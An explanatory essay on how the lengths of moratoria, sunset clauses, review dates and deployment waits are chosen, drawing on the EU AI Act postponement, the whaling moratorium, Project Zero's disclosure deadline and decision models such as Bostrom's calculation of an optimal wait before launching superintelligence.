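# How the length of moratoria, sunset clauses and review periods is chosen in technology governance

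## The kinds of time limit and where their lengths come from

Technology governance covers the laws, agreements and company policies that shape how people develop and use new technologies. Many of these carry a time limit. For example, a parliament may pass a law that expires after five years, or a company may hold back a finished product for two weeks. A good argument for having a time limit seldom settles how long it should be.

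### Six kinds of limit

A *moratorium* is a temporary stop on an activity. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás describes how a Nevada court suspended the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft while the state's transportation authority drafted rules for them. The authority was still drafting in July 2015, some eight months later. A moratorium on developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power is usually called a *pause*, as in the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

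A *regulatory freeze* is a temporary bar on making or enforcing rules while the activity they would govern continues. Its supporters often call it a learning period. Palm Beach County, Florida, adopted a small freeze in March 2015, letting Uber operate through September without paying the county's fees or meeting its vehicle-for-hire rules while officials considered new ones. A regulatory sandbox gives similar relief to a few selected firms under supervision. The European Union's AI Act allows companies to test AI systems in a sandbox for a limited time and shields them from administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

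A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, sixteen sections of the USA Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, were due to expire on 31 December 2005. A *review clause*, which is weaker, requires somebody to review the effectiveness of legislation within or at the end of a specified period, according to the official notes to the UK Government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. One set of regulations from 2023, for example, requires the UK Government to publish a first report before 6 April 2028 and further reports at most five years apart, but the regulations stay in force whether or not the reports appear.

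The other two kinds apply to products. A *review period* is the time an authority or tester has to examine a product before anyone may use or sell it, such as the months the US Food and Drug Administration spends reviewing a new drug application. A *waiting period*, also called *deployment lag* for AI models, is the minimum time that must pass before anyone may put a finished product or model to a given use. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, adopted a similar rule. It decided that from January 2020 it would by default wait a full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even if the software's maker fixed it sooner.

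| Kind | Who must hold still | Who has to act before the time runs out | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | People who carry on the activity | Anyone who wants a longer stop | The activity may resume |
| Regulatory freeze | Legislators or regulators | Anyone who wants a longer freeze | Rule-making and enforcement may resume |
| Sunset clause | Nobody; the law applies as usual | The legislature, if it wants to keep the law | The law lapses |
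| Review clause | Nobody; the law applies as usual | The minister or authority that owes the review | The law stays |
| Review period | The product's maker | The authority or tester | Depends on the scheme: the product stays off the market, or silence counts as approval |
| Waiting period | The product's maker or owner | Nobody, unless someone finds a reason to object | The use may begin |

The last column shows the *default at expiry*, which determines who benefits from delay. A law with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters find a majority to renew it, whereas a law with a review date stays in force unless its opponents find a majority to change it. The Nevada suspension was tied to the drafting of rules rather than to a date, so each month of delay kept the companies off the road.

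Laws often combine these forms. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, write that sunset clauses usually come with a duty to review, so that legislators have information when they decide whether to renew the law. People also use the terms loosely. The three EU lawmaking institutions have no agreed definition of a review clause, according to a parliamentary study quoted in the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018).

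### Why new technologies attract time limits

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in 1980 and called it the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know little early on because the technology is still changing and its effects show only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and build social and economic habits around it.

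A time limit gives people a chance to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. A moratorium keeps the technology at that stage, and a sunset clause keeps the law easy to change. But if the technology's effects appear only in use, a moratorium on use also prevents people from gathering evidence, and they may learn no more in two years than in two months. A moratorium is more useful when people can learn in another way, for example in a laboratory or a small trial, and its sensible length then depends on how long that learning takes.

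Collingridge proposed ways to respond to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite him in the literature on responsible innovation discuss only the dilemma itself. The remedies they recover from his work include keeping several technical options open, making a technology less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment. They add that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one of a few large, capital-intensive units. None of these remedies specifies a length of time. The dilemma is a reason to act early and keep decisions reversible, but it doesn't determine how long a time limit should be.

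Ranchordás addresses the same lack of knowledge by proposing experimental regulations for fast-moving products. These depart from existing law for a period set in advance, apply only to a limited group or territory, and end in an evaluation. People outside the trial remain under the old rule, so the regulator can compare the two groups. Where even a trial would be premature, she proposes a sunrise clause, which takes effect only once a stated condition is met. For example, driverless taxis could be allowed to carry passengers once they pass certain road safety tests.

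She offers two guidelines on length. The duration should suit the sector, especially its pace of change, and it should be long enough to produce meaningful results. She says the exact length depends on the case. The guidelines can conflict, as they do in her main example, ride-hailing platforms. These platforms change quickly, which favours a short trial, but she notes that some of their effects do not appear in the short run, which favours a long one. She does not say which guideline should take priority.

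American tax credits for renewable energy had a sunset clause and could be renewed for three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors could not know whether the credit would still exist when a wind farm began operating, and long-term investment slowed. Legislators could have looked up the development time before choosing the term.

In practice, the lengths of trials look more improvised. Portland, Oregon, planned a four-month pilot with Uber and Lyft, extended it, and had recommendations for permanent rules after six months. Ranchordás (2021) reports in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that regulatory sandboxes ran for six to twelve months in the United Kingdom and up to two years in France. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* gives a range of three months to two years. Some of that eightfold spread must reflect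 differences between banking apps and medical devices, but it is hard to tell how much because regulators set each duration case by case.

In a blog post, Ranchordás (2015) conceded that the real world is not a laboratory but argued that, with objective evaluation, "some facts will be better than none". Her later article is more critical of such trials. She finds that many cannot show whether the new rule caused the results or whether those results would hold elsewhere, and that in such cases the word "experiment" may give a political choice "a false appearance of objectivity". A trial's length can mislead in the same way, because six months sounds scientific even if nobody worked out what a trial that long could show.

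Extending a time limit is also a choice of length, and at least one court has asked for the reasons for it. In 1975 a US federal appeals court reviewed the Federal Power Commission's repeated extensions of an experimental programme of advance payments in the gas industry. The court found that the commission had too little data to show whether the programme was meeting its objectives at an acceptable cost, and sent the case back for more evidence.

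### Six bases for the number

Collingridge and Ranchordás mostly give reasons for having a limit. The *basis of the length* is the reason a limit is, for example, 90 days rather than 60. One way to find it is to ask what would have had to be different for the limit to be longer or shorter. The answer is usually one of six things, each of which leaves different evidence in the record: a measured fact, an estimate of the time a named task needs, an institution's calendar, a precedent, a bargain, or a round number chosen to signal seriousness or moderation.

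Quarantine is the standard example of a time limit whose length can rest on a *measured fact*. Health authorities measure how long after infection symptoms appear, choose the share of cases they want to catch, and calculate how many days that requires. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, and new data can change the result. The UK's Coronavirus Act of 2020 let officials detain people they suspected of being infectious for up to 14 days, as Molloy and colleagues mention. A reader could check whether that limit was based on measurement by looking for incubation data in the papers behind the Act.

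When a time limit is based on an *estimate of the time a task needs*, there is a work plan that lists the steps, the people and the weeks for each. European Commission guidance from 2017 contains a rough version of such an estimate, under which officials should normally evaluate a law only once they have at least three full years of data. The European Court of Auditors checked whether actual review deadlines follow this kind of reasoning, and found no consistent link between the type of review and its timing in the 34 laws it examined from 2014 to 2016. One law required an evaluation three years after it began to apply, which would leave no time to write the evaluation once the third year's data were in. Another required only an implementation report, due after ten years. Many deadlines were set at four or five years regardless of the review's purpose.

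The Commission then missed most of its deadlines. In the auditors' wider sample, 69 of 85 reviews were late, by an average of just over a year. Member states were partly at fault because some were late in applying the law or sending in their reports. Still, such widespread delays suggest that the drafters had not asked how long the work would take.

The influence of an *institution's calendar* is often visible in the date. Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 ended certain powers on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006, unless both houses voted to extend them. Waiting until the fifteenth sitting day ensures that members are back in the chamber and have had time to vote, but has no basis in facts about terrorism. The British reporting date of 6 April is the first day of the tax year. The calendar may explain only the exact day in such cases, so the choice of roughly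 five years needs a separate explanation. Sitting timetables and budget rules are the places to look.

When a length comes from a *precedent*, the same figure appears in an earlier text, often with the same wording around it. Blanket rules create many precedents at once by applying one figure to many texts. Australia's Legislation Act 2003, for example, makes legislative instruments expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date. The ten-year figure cannot reflect the subject matter of each instrument, whatever its merits as a general policy.

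It is easier to assume that a time limit's length came from a *bargain* than to prove it. Molloy and colleagues describe sunset clauses as a way to win over opponents of a bill, and Ranchordás makes the same point about experiments. This explains why a law has a limit, but showing that bargaining also set the length requires drafting history, such as earlier drafts with different numbers or an amendment that traded years for votes. In Ireland, the Council for Civil Liberties campaigned for a sunset clause in the emergency health law of 2020, and the law received one dated 9 November 2020. The campaign accounts for the clause but not for the choice of date.

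The last kind is the *round number chosen as a signal*. Sponsors choose a long limit to show that they take the matter seriously, or a middling one to show that they are being moderate. The evidence for this is speeches and announcements that justify the number by how serious or moderate it sounds, together with the absence of any calculation or plan from before the announcement. A calculation that first appears after the number is public is a defence of it and may have had no part in the choice.

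The length of a time limit can also have more than one basis. Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of the company and called it "middle-of-the-road" and "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry". The same announcement cited the 120-day policy of the Zero Day Initiative, another programme that reports software flaws. Google was thus appealing to precedent and moderation, and making some claim about how long a repair takes. We would need the internal discussion to know how much each reason mattered.

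### What a conventional number is good for

A time limit can be useful even if no calculation supports its length. Suppose that software makers and the researchers who find flaws would all accept any repair deadline between 60 and 120 days. It matters most that they use the same number, and they settle on a familiar one because each side expects the other to choose it. Economists call this a focal point. A fixed number is also easy to check. Anyone can count 90 days and see whether a repair exists, but with "a reasonable time" the two sides would have to argue about the deadline for every flaw.

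Google Project Zero (2019) also makes the default plain, telling each software maker in its first report that the flaw will become public at the deadline if users have no fix by then. Security Magazine reported that by early 2020 makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within the 90 days. Makers can therefore meet the deadline, but 90 days may not be the best length, because people work to the deadline they have and 60 days might have worked nearly as well.

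Google has also kept the 90-day limit while changing the rules around it, which it could do because the limit was already well known. In 2015 it published a flaw as soon as a fix came out. In 2020 it switched to waiting the full 90 days even if a fix came out sooner, and under the present policy it publishes 30 days after a fix. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of telling the maker about a flaw, that it has found one and when the 90 days end. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, defends these announcements by arguing that a "fair, simple, consistent and transparent policy" is worth some inconvenience to a minority of software makers.

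Fixed deadlines suit software flaws unusually well. The flaws are numerous, each matters little relative to the whole, and if a deadline is too short, the share of repairs that miss it will soon make that clear. A moratorium on a whole technology may happen only once. Its sponsors still benefit from choosing a length that everybody can remember and check, but they will have no series of earlier cases from which to judge whether it was too short.

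## Deciding whether a limit ends on a date, on a condition, or on both

Before choosing a length, the drafter of a time limit has to decide what will end it. The limit can end on a date that anyone can work out in advance, as Project Zero's 90 days do, or when a condition is met. When the US government paused funding for risky virus research in 2014, for example, the pause was to last until officials had adopted a policy for reviewing the experiments. The drafter can also combine the two by adding a long-stop date, on which the limit ends even if nobody has met the condition.

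### Who decides, and who can afford to wait

| Design | Who decides when the limit ends | How people can game it | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whoever sets the date | Fail to prepare, then ask for more time | People who want the limit to end |
| End condition | Whoever certifies that the condition holds | Slow the work, or dispute what the condition means | People who want the limit to last |
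| Condition with a long-stop date | The certifier, until the long-stop date | Slow the work until the long-stop date | People who want the limit to last, but only up to that date |

What happens if the two sides fail to agree affects how willing each is to negotiate. Suppose a parliament bans a kind of experiment for two years while it drafts safety rules. Laboratories that dislike the draft can reject every compromise, because after two years they will be free to resume without rules. If the ban instead lasts until parliament adopts rules, the laboratories need a deal and opponents of the experiments can hold out. Adding a long-stop date, when the ban ends even if no rules have been adopted, limits how long the opponents can do so. It also gives them a reason to settle, since they may get no rules once the date passes.

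The side that benefits from delay changes when the limit applies to a regulator. If a government postpones a rule until companies have the guidance they need, the companies gain from every month the guidance is missing.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The European Union has tried both dates and conditions on the same set of rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The original law set fixed start dates for these requirements of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

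Companies were expected to rely on harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical methods, but the standards were late. The European Commission was also late with its guidance, and member states were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, combined a condition with final deadlines. The requirements would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support for compliance was available, and to AI in products after twelve months. If the confirmation came late or never, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

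The condition could therefore only bring the rules forward from the long-stop dates. For stand-alone systems, it would have made a difference only if the Commission had confirmed readiness before 2 June 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, so the Commission would have had about ten months to do this. During that time, companies would have known only that the rules might start on any day from early 2027 to 2 December 2027, with six months' notice.

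The condition was also loosely drafted. The necessary support "may include" standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the Commission could arguably have declared the support ready on the basis of its own guidelines. The condition did not cover the national authorities, although the Commission blamed their late appointment for part of the problem.

### Why legislators dropped the condition

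The Council, where member states' ministers amend and adopt laws jointly with the European Parliament, dropped the condition in its first redraft. Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, proposed fixed dates in January 2026 "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market", according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a note to national delegations. The European Parliament's draft report made the same change. The full Parliament voted for fixed dates by 569 to 45 on 26 March, also for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Both institutions had therefore dropped the condition before they began negotiating with each other, so neither can have given it up as a concession in those talks.

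The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects member states' written comments. Germany agreed that the standards were indispensable but argued that a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It also asked which criteria the Commission would use to judge whether the support was adequate. If the condition stayed, Germany wanted member states to have a bigger part in that judgement, because their authorities would police most of the systems. Estonia and Ireland asked for fixed dates for legal certainty, and Denmark and Sweden also supported fixed dates.

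Businesses disagreed about when the rules should start. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to wait for standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. A likely reason is that large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a law without standards, so they mainly need to know when to be ready, whereas small firms may be unable to comply until the standards are written.

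The need for certainty explains why legislators wanted a date, but not which dates they chose, since any date would have provided it. They adopted the Commission's two long-stop dates, which guaranteed companies the longest delay possible under the original proposal. Germany had suggested delaying the rules by twelve months for both groups, which would have meant that the rules for stand-alone systems started in August 2027.

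The final text of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives little explanation for its dates. According to the preamble, they provide the necessary time to adapt, and the gap between the dates for stand-alone systems and for AI in products is consistent with the gap in the original Act. However, the original gap was twelve months and the new one is eight, because stand-alone systems received a delay of sixteen months and AI in products a delay of twelve. The preamble does not explain why the delays differ.

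An impact assessment might have done so, but the Commission did not carry one out. It said there were no policy options that it "could meaningfully" test and compare. This is hard to accept, because member states and industry were arguing over at least three: a condition, the later fixed dates and Germany's twelve months. Austria also proposed applying the requirements on time and postponing only the penalties. Authorities could then have spent the first months giving guidance and asking for corrections.

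The fixed dates also leave the original problem unsolved, because the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. Legislators added to the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but a preamble isn't binding in the way an article is. Denmark had asked for a firmer commitment, with guidelines on which systems count as high-risk due at least six months before the rules apply. It pointed out that the Commission had already missed a February 2026 deadline for those guidelines.

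The original date still influenced the negotiations. If the institutions had failed to agree, the requirements for stand-alone systems would have applied on 2 August 2026, and the postponement took effect only six days earlier. This put pressure on everyone who wanted a delay, and it may also have helped those who wanted other measures in the same law. Finland objected to adding new prohibitions because they could push adoption closer to August. Belgium supported a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, but warned that it should not hold up the rest of the law. The final law included the ban despite these concerns.

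One smaller deadline does look like a bargain over the number itself. The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. For systems already on the market by 2 August 2026, the Commission proposed six extra months. Parliament wanted three, and several member states, including Belgium, Greece and Spain, wanted none. The final law gives four, which negotiators could have reached without calculating how long marking takes to implement.

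### Review dates that leave the limit in place

Article 112 of the AI Act also sets dates for reviewing the Act, but no rule expires on them. As adopted in 2024, the article requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must also report on several specific matters by 2 August 2028 and evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then do each again every four years.

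When the Commission proposed postponing the rules, it did not propose moving the review dates. On the 2024 timetable, the first general evaluation would have come three years after the requirements for stand-alone systems began to apply, which would have provided the three full years of data that the Commission's own guidance asks for. The postponement would leave twenty months of data for those systems and only twelve for AI in products. Anyone who postpones a rule should therefore check which reviews depend on its start date.

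The moratorium on commercial whaling is probably the most famous case of people mistaking a review date for an end date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The same provision called for a comprehensive assessment of the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest", after which the governments would consider other limits. The limits would stay at zero until three quarters of the members voting agreed to change them, though a whaling country could read the provision as a pause of about five years.

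The scientists had assessed only some of the stocks by 1990. They also developed a procedure for calculating how many whales could be caught safely, which the governments accepted in 1994 but have never used to set commercial catches. The governments could not agree on an inspection system to go with it, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling however healthy the stocks were, a disagreement that more research could not have resolved.

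The requirement for a three-quarters majority did much to decide the outcome. The whaling moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed. From then on, just over a quarter of the votes was enough to keep it. Japan's 2018 proposal to return to commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27, and even a simple majority would not have been enough to pass it. If the zero limits had been due to lapse in 1990 unless members renewed them, the whaling countries could have used the same rule to block renewal with just over a quarter of the votes.

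The whaling moratorium already gave countries that opposed whaling what they wanted, so they had little reason to offer a deal. The whaling countries found ways around it. Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had lodged a formal objection, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

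### A condition that nobody can certify

The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a limit that would end on conditions alone, with no date. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not name anyone to decide when these two conditions are met.

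Governments could ask an expert panel to certify whether a broad scientific consensus exists, much as they ask the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess climate research. The choice of members might determine the panel's answer. Researchers at AI companies know the most advanced systems best, but their employers would profit if the panel certified a consensus. A panel without them would be more independent but less well informed. Governments would also have to define "broad". They could require, say, four fifths of the panel to agree in two successive years, but they would have to justify both thresholds.

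Certifying public support raises different problems. An opinion poll is quick, but its result can depend on the wording of the question. A parliamentary vote or a referendum has more authority, but only within one country, while people everywhere would be exposed to the risks. The statement leaves open whether support in the country where the developer is based would be enough.

Scientists would also have to agree that a system will be safe before anyone has built it, relying on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. This is a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma. Supporters of the statement can fairly reply that the burden of proof belongs on those who want to build something so dangerous, and that a public appeal of a few lines is not a draft treaty. But anyone who turned the statement into law would have to name a certifier. Without one, the prohibition would in practice last until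 the legislature repealed it.

### Permanent limits and premature endings

Two cases suggest, though they don't establish, that whether an end condition makes a temporary limit permanent depends on who must agree that the condition has been met, and whether they want the limit to end. The whaling moratorium, which seems to support critics of end conditions, could end only with the consent of countries that preferred to keep it. The pause in funding virus research ended after three years, once the US government had adopted its review policy. The government had imposed the pause and could meet the condition itself by finishing that policy.

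Critics of fixed dates object that the date arrives before the work is finished. This happened with the high-risk rules, whose standards were not ready for August 2026. But the rules did not take effect then, because a large majority of legislators wanted more time and could vote for it. A company can extend a limit it sets for itself even more easily, and Anthropic said its 2026 delay of a training run would last "at least" six weeks. The risk of a limit ending too early is greater where extending it needs broad agreement, as it would among the whaling countries.

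A fixed date is the better choice when the people who set the limit can easily extend it and must explain why. Its weakness is that people learn from repeated extensions to stop preparing. If the EU's standards are late again in 2027, companies that prepared for August 2026 will have good reason to wait for another postponement.

Where an extension would be hard to obtain, it is usually safer to use a condition with a long-stop date, on which the limit ends even if the condition has not been met. The condition should be a task somebody can finish, and a named body should have to rule on it by a set day. The long-stop date should also be late enough for the condition to affect when the limit ends. The Commission's proposal left only about ten months for this, a small benefit compared with the uncertainty it would have caused.

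## Calculating how long to wait

Someone choosing a date can sometimes calculate it. Waiting another month is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm by more than the loss the delay causes. Early months often reduce harm the most, because researchers solve the easiest problems first, while each month of delay may cause about as much loss as the one before. The wait should end when the reduction in harm from another month no longer exceeds that loss.

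### A simple model

Suppose a company has a product that might cause a disaster. Let p be the probability of disaster if the company releases the product today, L the size of the loss, and c the cost of each year of delay. Research during the delay removes a constant share of the remaining risk, at a rate r. After t years the probability has fallen to p·exp(−rt), so the total expected cost of waiting t years is

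p·L·exp(−rt) + c·t

The expected loss shrinks with time while the cost of delay grows. At time t, further waiting reduces the expected loss at a rate of r·p·L·exp(−rt) a year and costs c a year. The wait should end when these are equal, which gives

best wait = (1/r) · ln(p·r·L/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, the best wait is zero, because even the first day costs more than it saves.

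Take a 10% risk of losing 1,000, with each year of delay costing 10. The units could be millions of pounds. The best wait then depends on how fast researchers reduce the risk:

| Learning rate r | Share of remaining risk removed in a year | Best wait | Risk left at release | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | None | 10% | 100 |
| 0.27 | 24% | 3.7 years | 3.7% | 74 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 3.2 years | 2% | 52 |
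| 5 | 99% | 0.8 years | 0.2% | 10 |

If researchers reduce the risk at the slowest rate, a year's wait lowers the expected loss by about 5 but causes a loss of 10 through delay, so waiting isn't worthwhile. At the fastest rate, they remove nearly all the risk within months, and waiting longer achieves little. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates, where each year prevents more loss than it causes but leaves enough risk to make another year worthwhile.

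The model also gives a maximum wait when the speed of research is unknown. In the example, ten years of delay would cost 100, as much as the expected loss from releasing today. Whatever the learning rate, the best wait is at most about 37% (1/e) of those ten years, or 3.7 years. Justifying a five-year wait would require a higher estimate of the risk or the loss, or a lower cost of delay.

A legislature that picks a round number of about the right size loses little by not calculating the wait more exactly. At a learning rate of 0.5, the total expected cost is 52 with the best wait, 57 with a wait of two years and 58 with a wait of five, but 83 with a wait of six months.

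Slow research can reduce the best remaining wait to zero, which can seem perverse. Suppose officials expect a learning rate of 0.5 and plan to wait about three years, but after a year the risk has fallen only from 10% to 9.5%. If they conclude that the true rate is 0.05 and recalculate, the best remaining wait is zero. This is because the model only compares release dates and leaves out the option of a ban. When research has stalled, officials should therefore compare the product's total benefit with the remaining expected loss, which is 95 here, and ban the product if the benefit isn't larger. Stalled research can justify a release or a ban, but it is a poor reason to extend a moratorium unless someone has a better research plan.

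### Waiting for information

Waiting can also be useful if it shows whether a product is dangerous, even if it makes the product no safer. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, when better information is on its way. People who compare only average outcomes overlook this value and make irreversible choices too readily.

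Suppose a product is worth 150 over its life if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefit and causes a loss of 1,000. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 35. Suppose also that a one-year test would determine whether the product is safe, and that the delay would reduce the value of a safe product by 10. Waiting and releasing the product only if it is safe is then worth 0.9 × 140, or 126. If the company would release the product whatever the result, waiting is worth only 26, which is less than releasing it now, so the test justifies the delay only if the company is willing to cancel a dangerous product.

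The gain from waiting also depends on the harm being hard to undo. If the company could withdraw a dangerous product early and limit the loss to 50, releasing it now would be worth 130, slightly more than waiting for the test. And if the danger shows only when many people use the product, as Collingridge feared with young technologies, delaying the release would not reveal it.

Option value gives a clear basis for setting the length of a moratorium when the information will come from a known task, such as a test. If the test takes a year, the moratorium should last a year plus the time officials need to act on the result. Option value is less useful when nobody can say which test would settle the matter.

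### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of those alive today count. He treats delay as dangerous in itself, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who could have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon.

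He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, so that the yearly death rate, m₀, is 1/40. A successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years and a death rate, m₁, of 1/1,400. A failed launch kills everyone. The probability of failure is p₀ today and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. If the launch comes after t years, the expected remaining life of a person alive today is

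(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀·exp(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the time they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die while waiting or in the launch itself. The launch date that gives the longest expected life is

best wait = (1/r) · ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or zero if that is negative. The formula has the same shape as the simple one, with deaths during the delay in place of c, so the longest waits again go with middling rates of progress. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show this for a starting risk of 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year, people should launch at once. If it removes 10% a year they should wait 9.4 years, at 50% a year 3.9 years, and at 99% a year just under one.

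Bostrom published the formula, so others can check his results. One reader recalculated the table and found a misprint. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

The formula also implies how much risk people should accept at launch, and this level does not depend on the initial risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the wait ends once the probability of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. This threshold is very high because, in the formula, success gives people 1,400 years of life instead of the 40 they would otherwise expect, and people not yet born are not counted.

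Bostrom also tries other ways of valuing life. The table below applies them to a single case, in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The last row comes from a reader who changed Bostrom's model in the online discussion.

| What people value | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months |
| Future years count for less, at a discount of 3% a year | 2.6 years |
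| The same discount, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | None |
| As in the row above, but extra years add less value the longer a life already is | 1.1 years |
| Every year counts equally, but people give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations | 11 years |

The risk and the rate of progress are the same in every row, so the calculated wait varies from zero to 11 years only because of different moral choices, which no experiment could settle.

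### Objections to counting only living people

Many critics in that discussion objected that the calculation leaves out future generations. One argued that by the same logic our ancestors should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people also want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that continues after them.

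Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the living-people view as the whole truth. He favours a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several ethical theories, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies on its own. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on today's population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. But governments do spend money on those things, and the reader's recalculation suggests even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference. Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years and reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

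Another critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify longer waits, because fewer people would die in the meantime. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best wait from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He answered the critic only in general terms, noting that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far.

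### Whether yearly recalculation would postpone the launch forever

A reader raised a different objection, asking whether the wait would ever end if people repeated the calculation. Suppose it gives a wait of three years. A year later, people still have about 40 years left to live on average, so it might give three years again.

In Bostrom's basic model, recalculating the wait after a year does not push back the end date if research has gone as expected. The risk is lower by then, and the remaining wait is exactly one year shorter. For a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait drops from 9.4 years to 8.4. It fails to get shorter only if the risk has not fallen, for example because research was disappointing or because developers have meanwhile built more dangerous systems.

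People may still postpone the launch for reasons the calculation leaves out, two of which Bostrom discusses in a footnote. People tend to give special weight to immediate dangers, so they may keep putting off the launch each time the day comes. And if the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but he worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

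As a safeguard, whoever sets the wait should write down how much they expect the risk to fall by each review. If it has fallen by that much, reviewers have no new reason to extend the wait.

### When the wait should come

Bostrom's best-known conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a two-phase version of the model. In the first phase, developers are still working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the second, they have such a system but wait before deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of this wait, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their research.

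His scenarios assume that research removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI is available immediately and the rate for those five years is 5%, the best waiting period is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. If developers could also control how quickly they reach AGI, in many scenarios they should reach it quickly, because research is more productive once they have it.

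The three lengths are the times at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. The first is 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, and adding one year and then five gives 1.3 and 6.3. If the burst of fast progress lasted two years instead of 1.3, many of the answers would change too. The case for waiting after the system exists depends only on research being more productive then, which is plausible. But the figure of about a year depends on how long the burst lasts, and nobody has observed such a burst.

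In a further version of the model, developers test the system as they improve it and use the results to decide whether to keep waiting. Testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others. In one scenario, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, the wait rises from 3.9 years to 5.1 and the risk falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. The expected outcome improves in every scenario, though by less than 4%. Bostrom assumed infrequent tests that cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so better tests could improve the outcome much more. As in the option-value example, testing helps only if developers act on the results.

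Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

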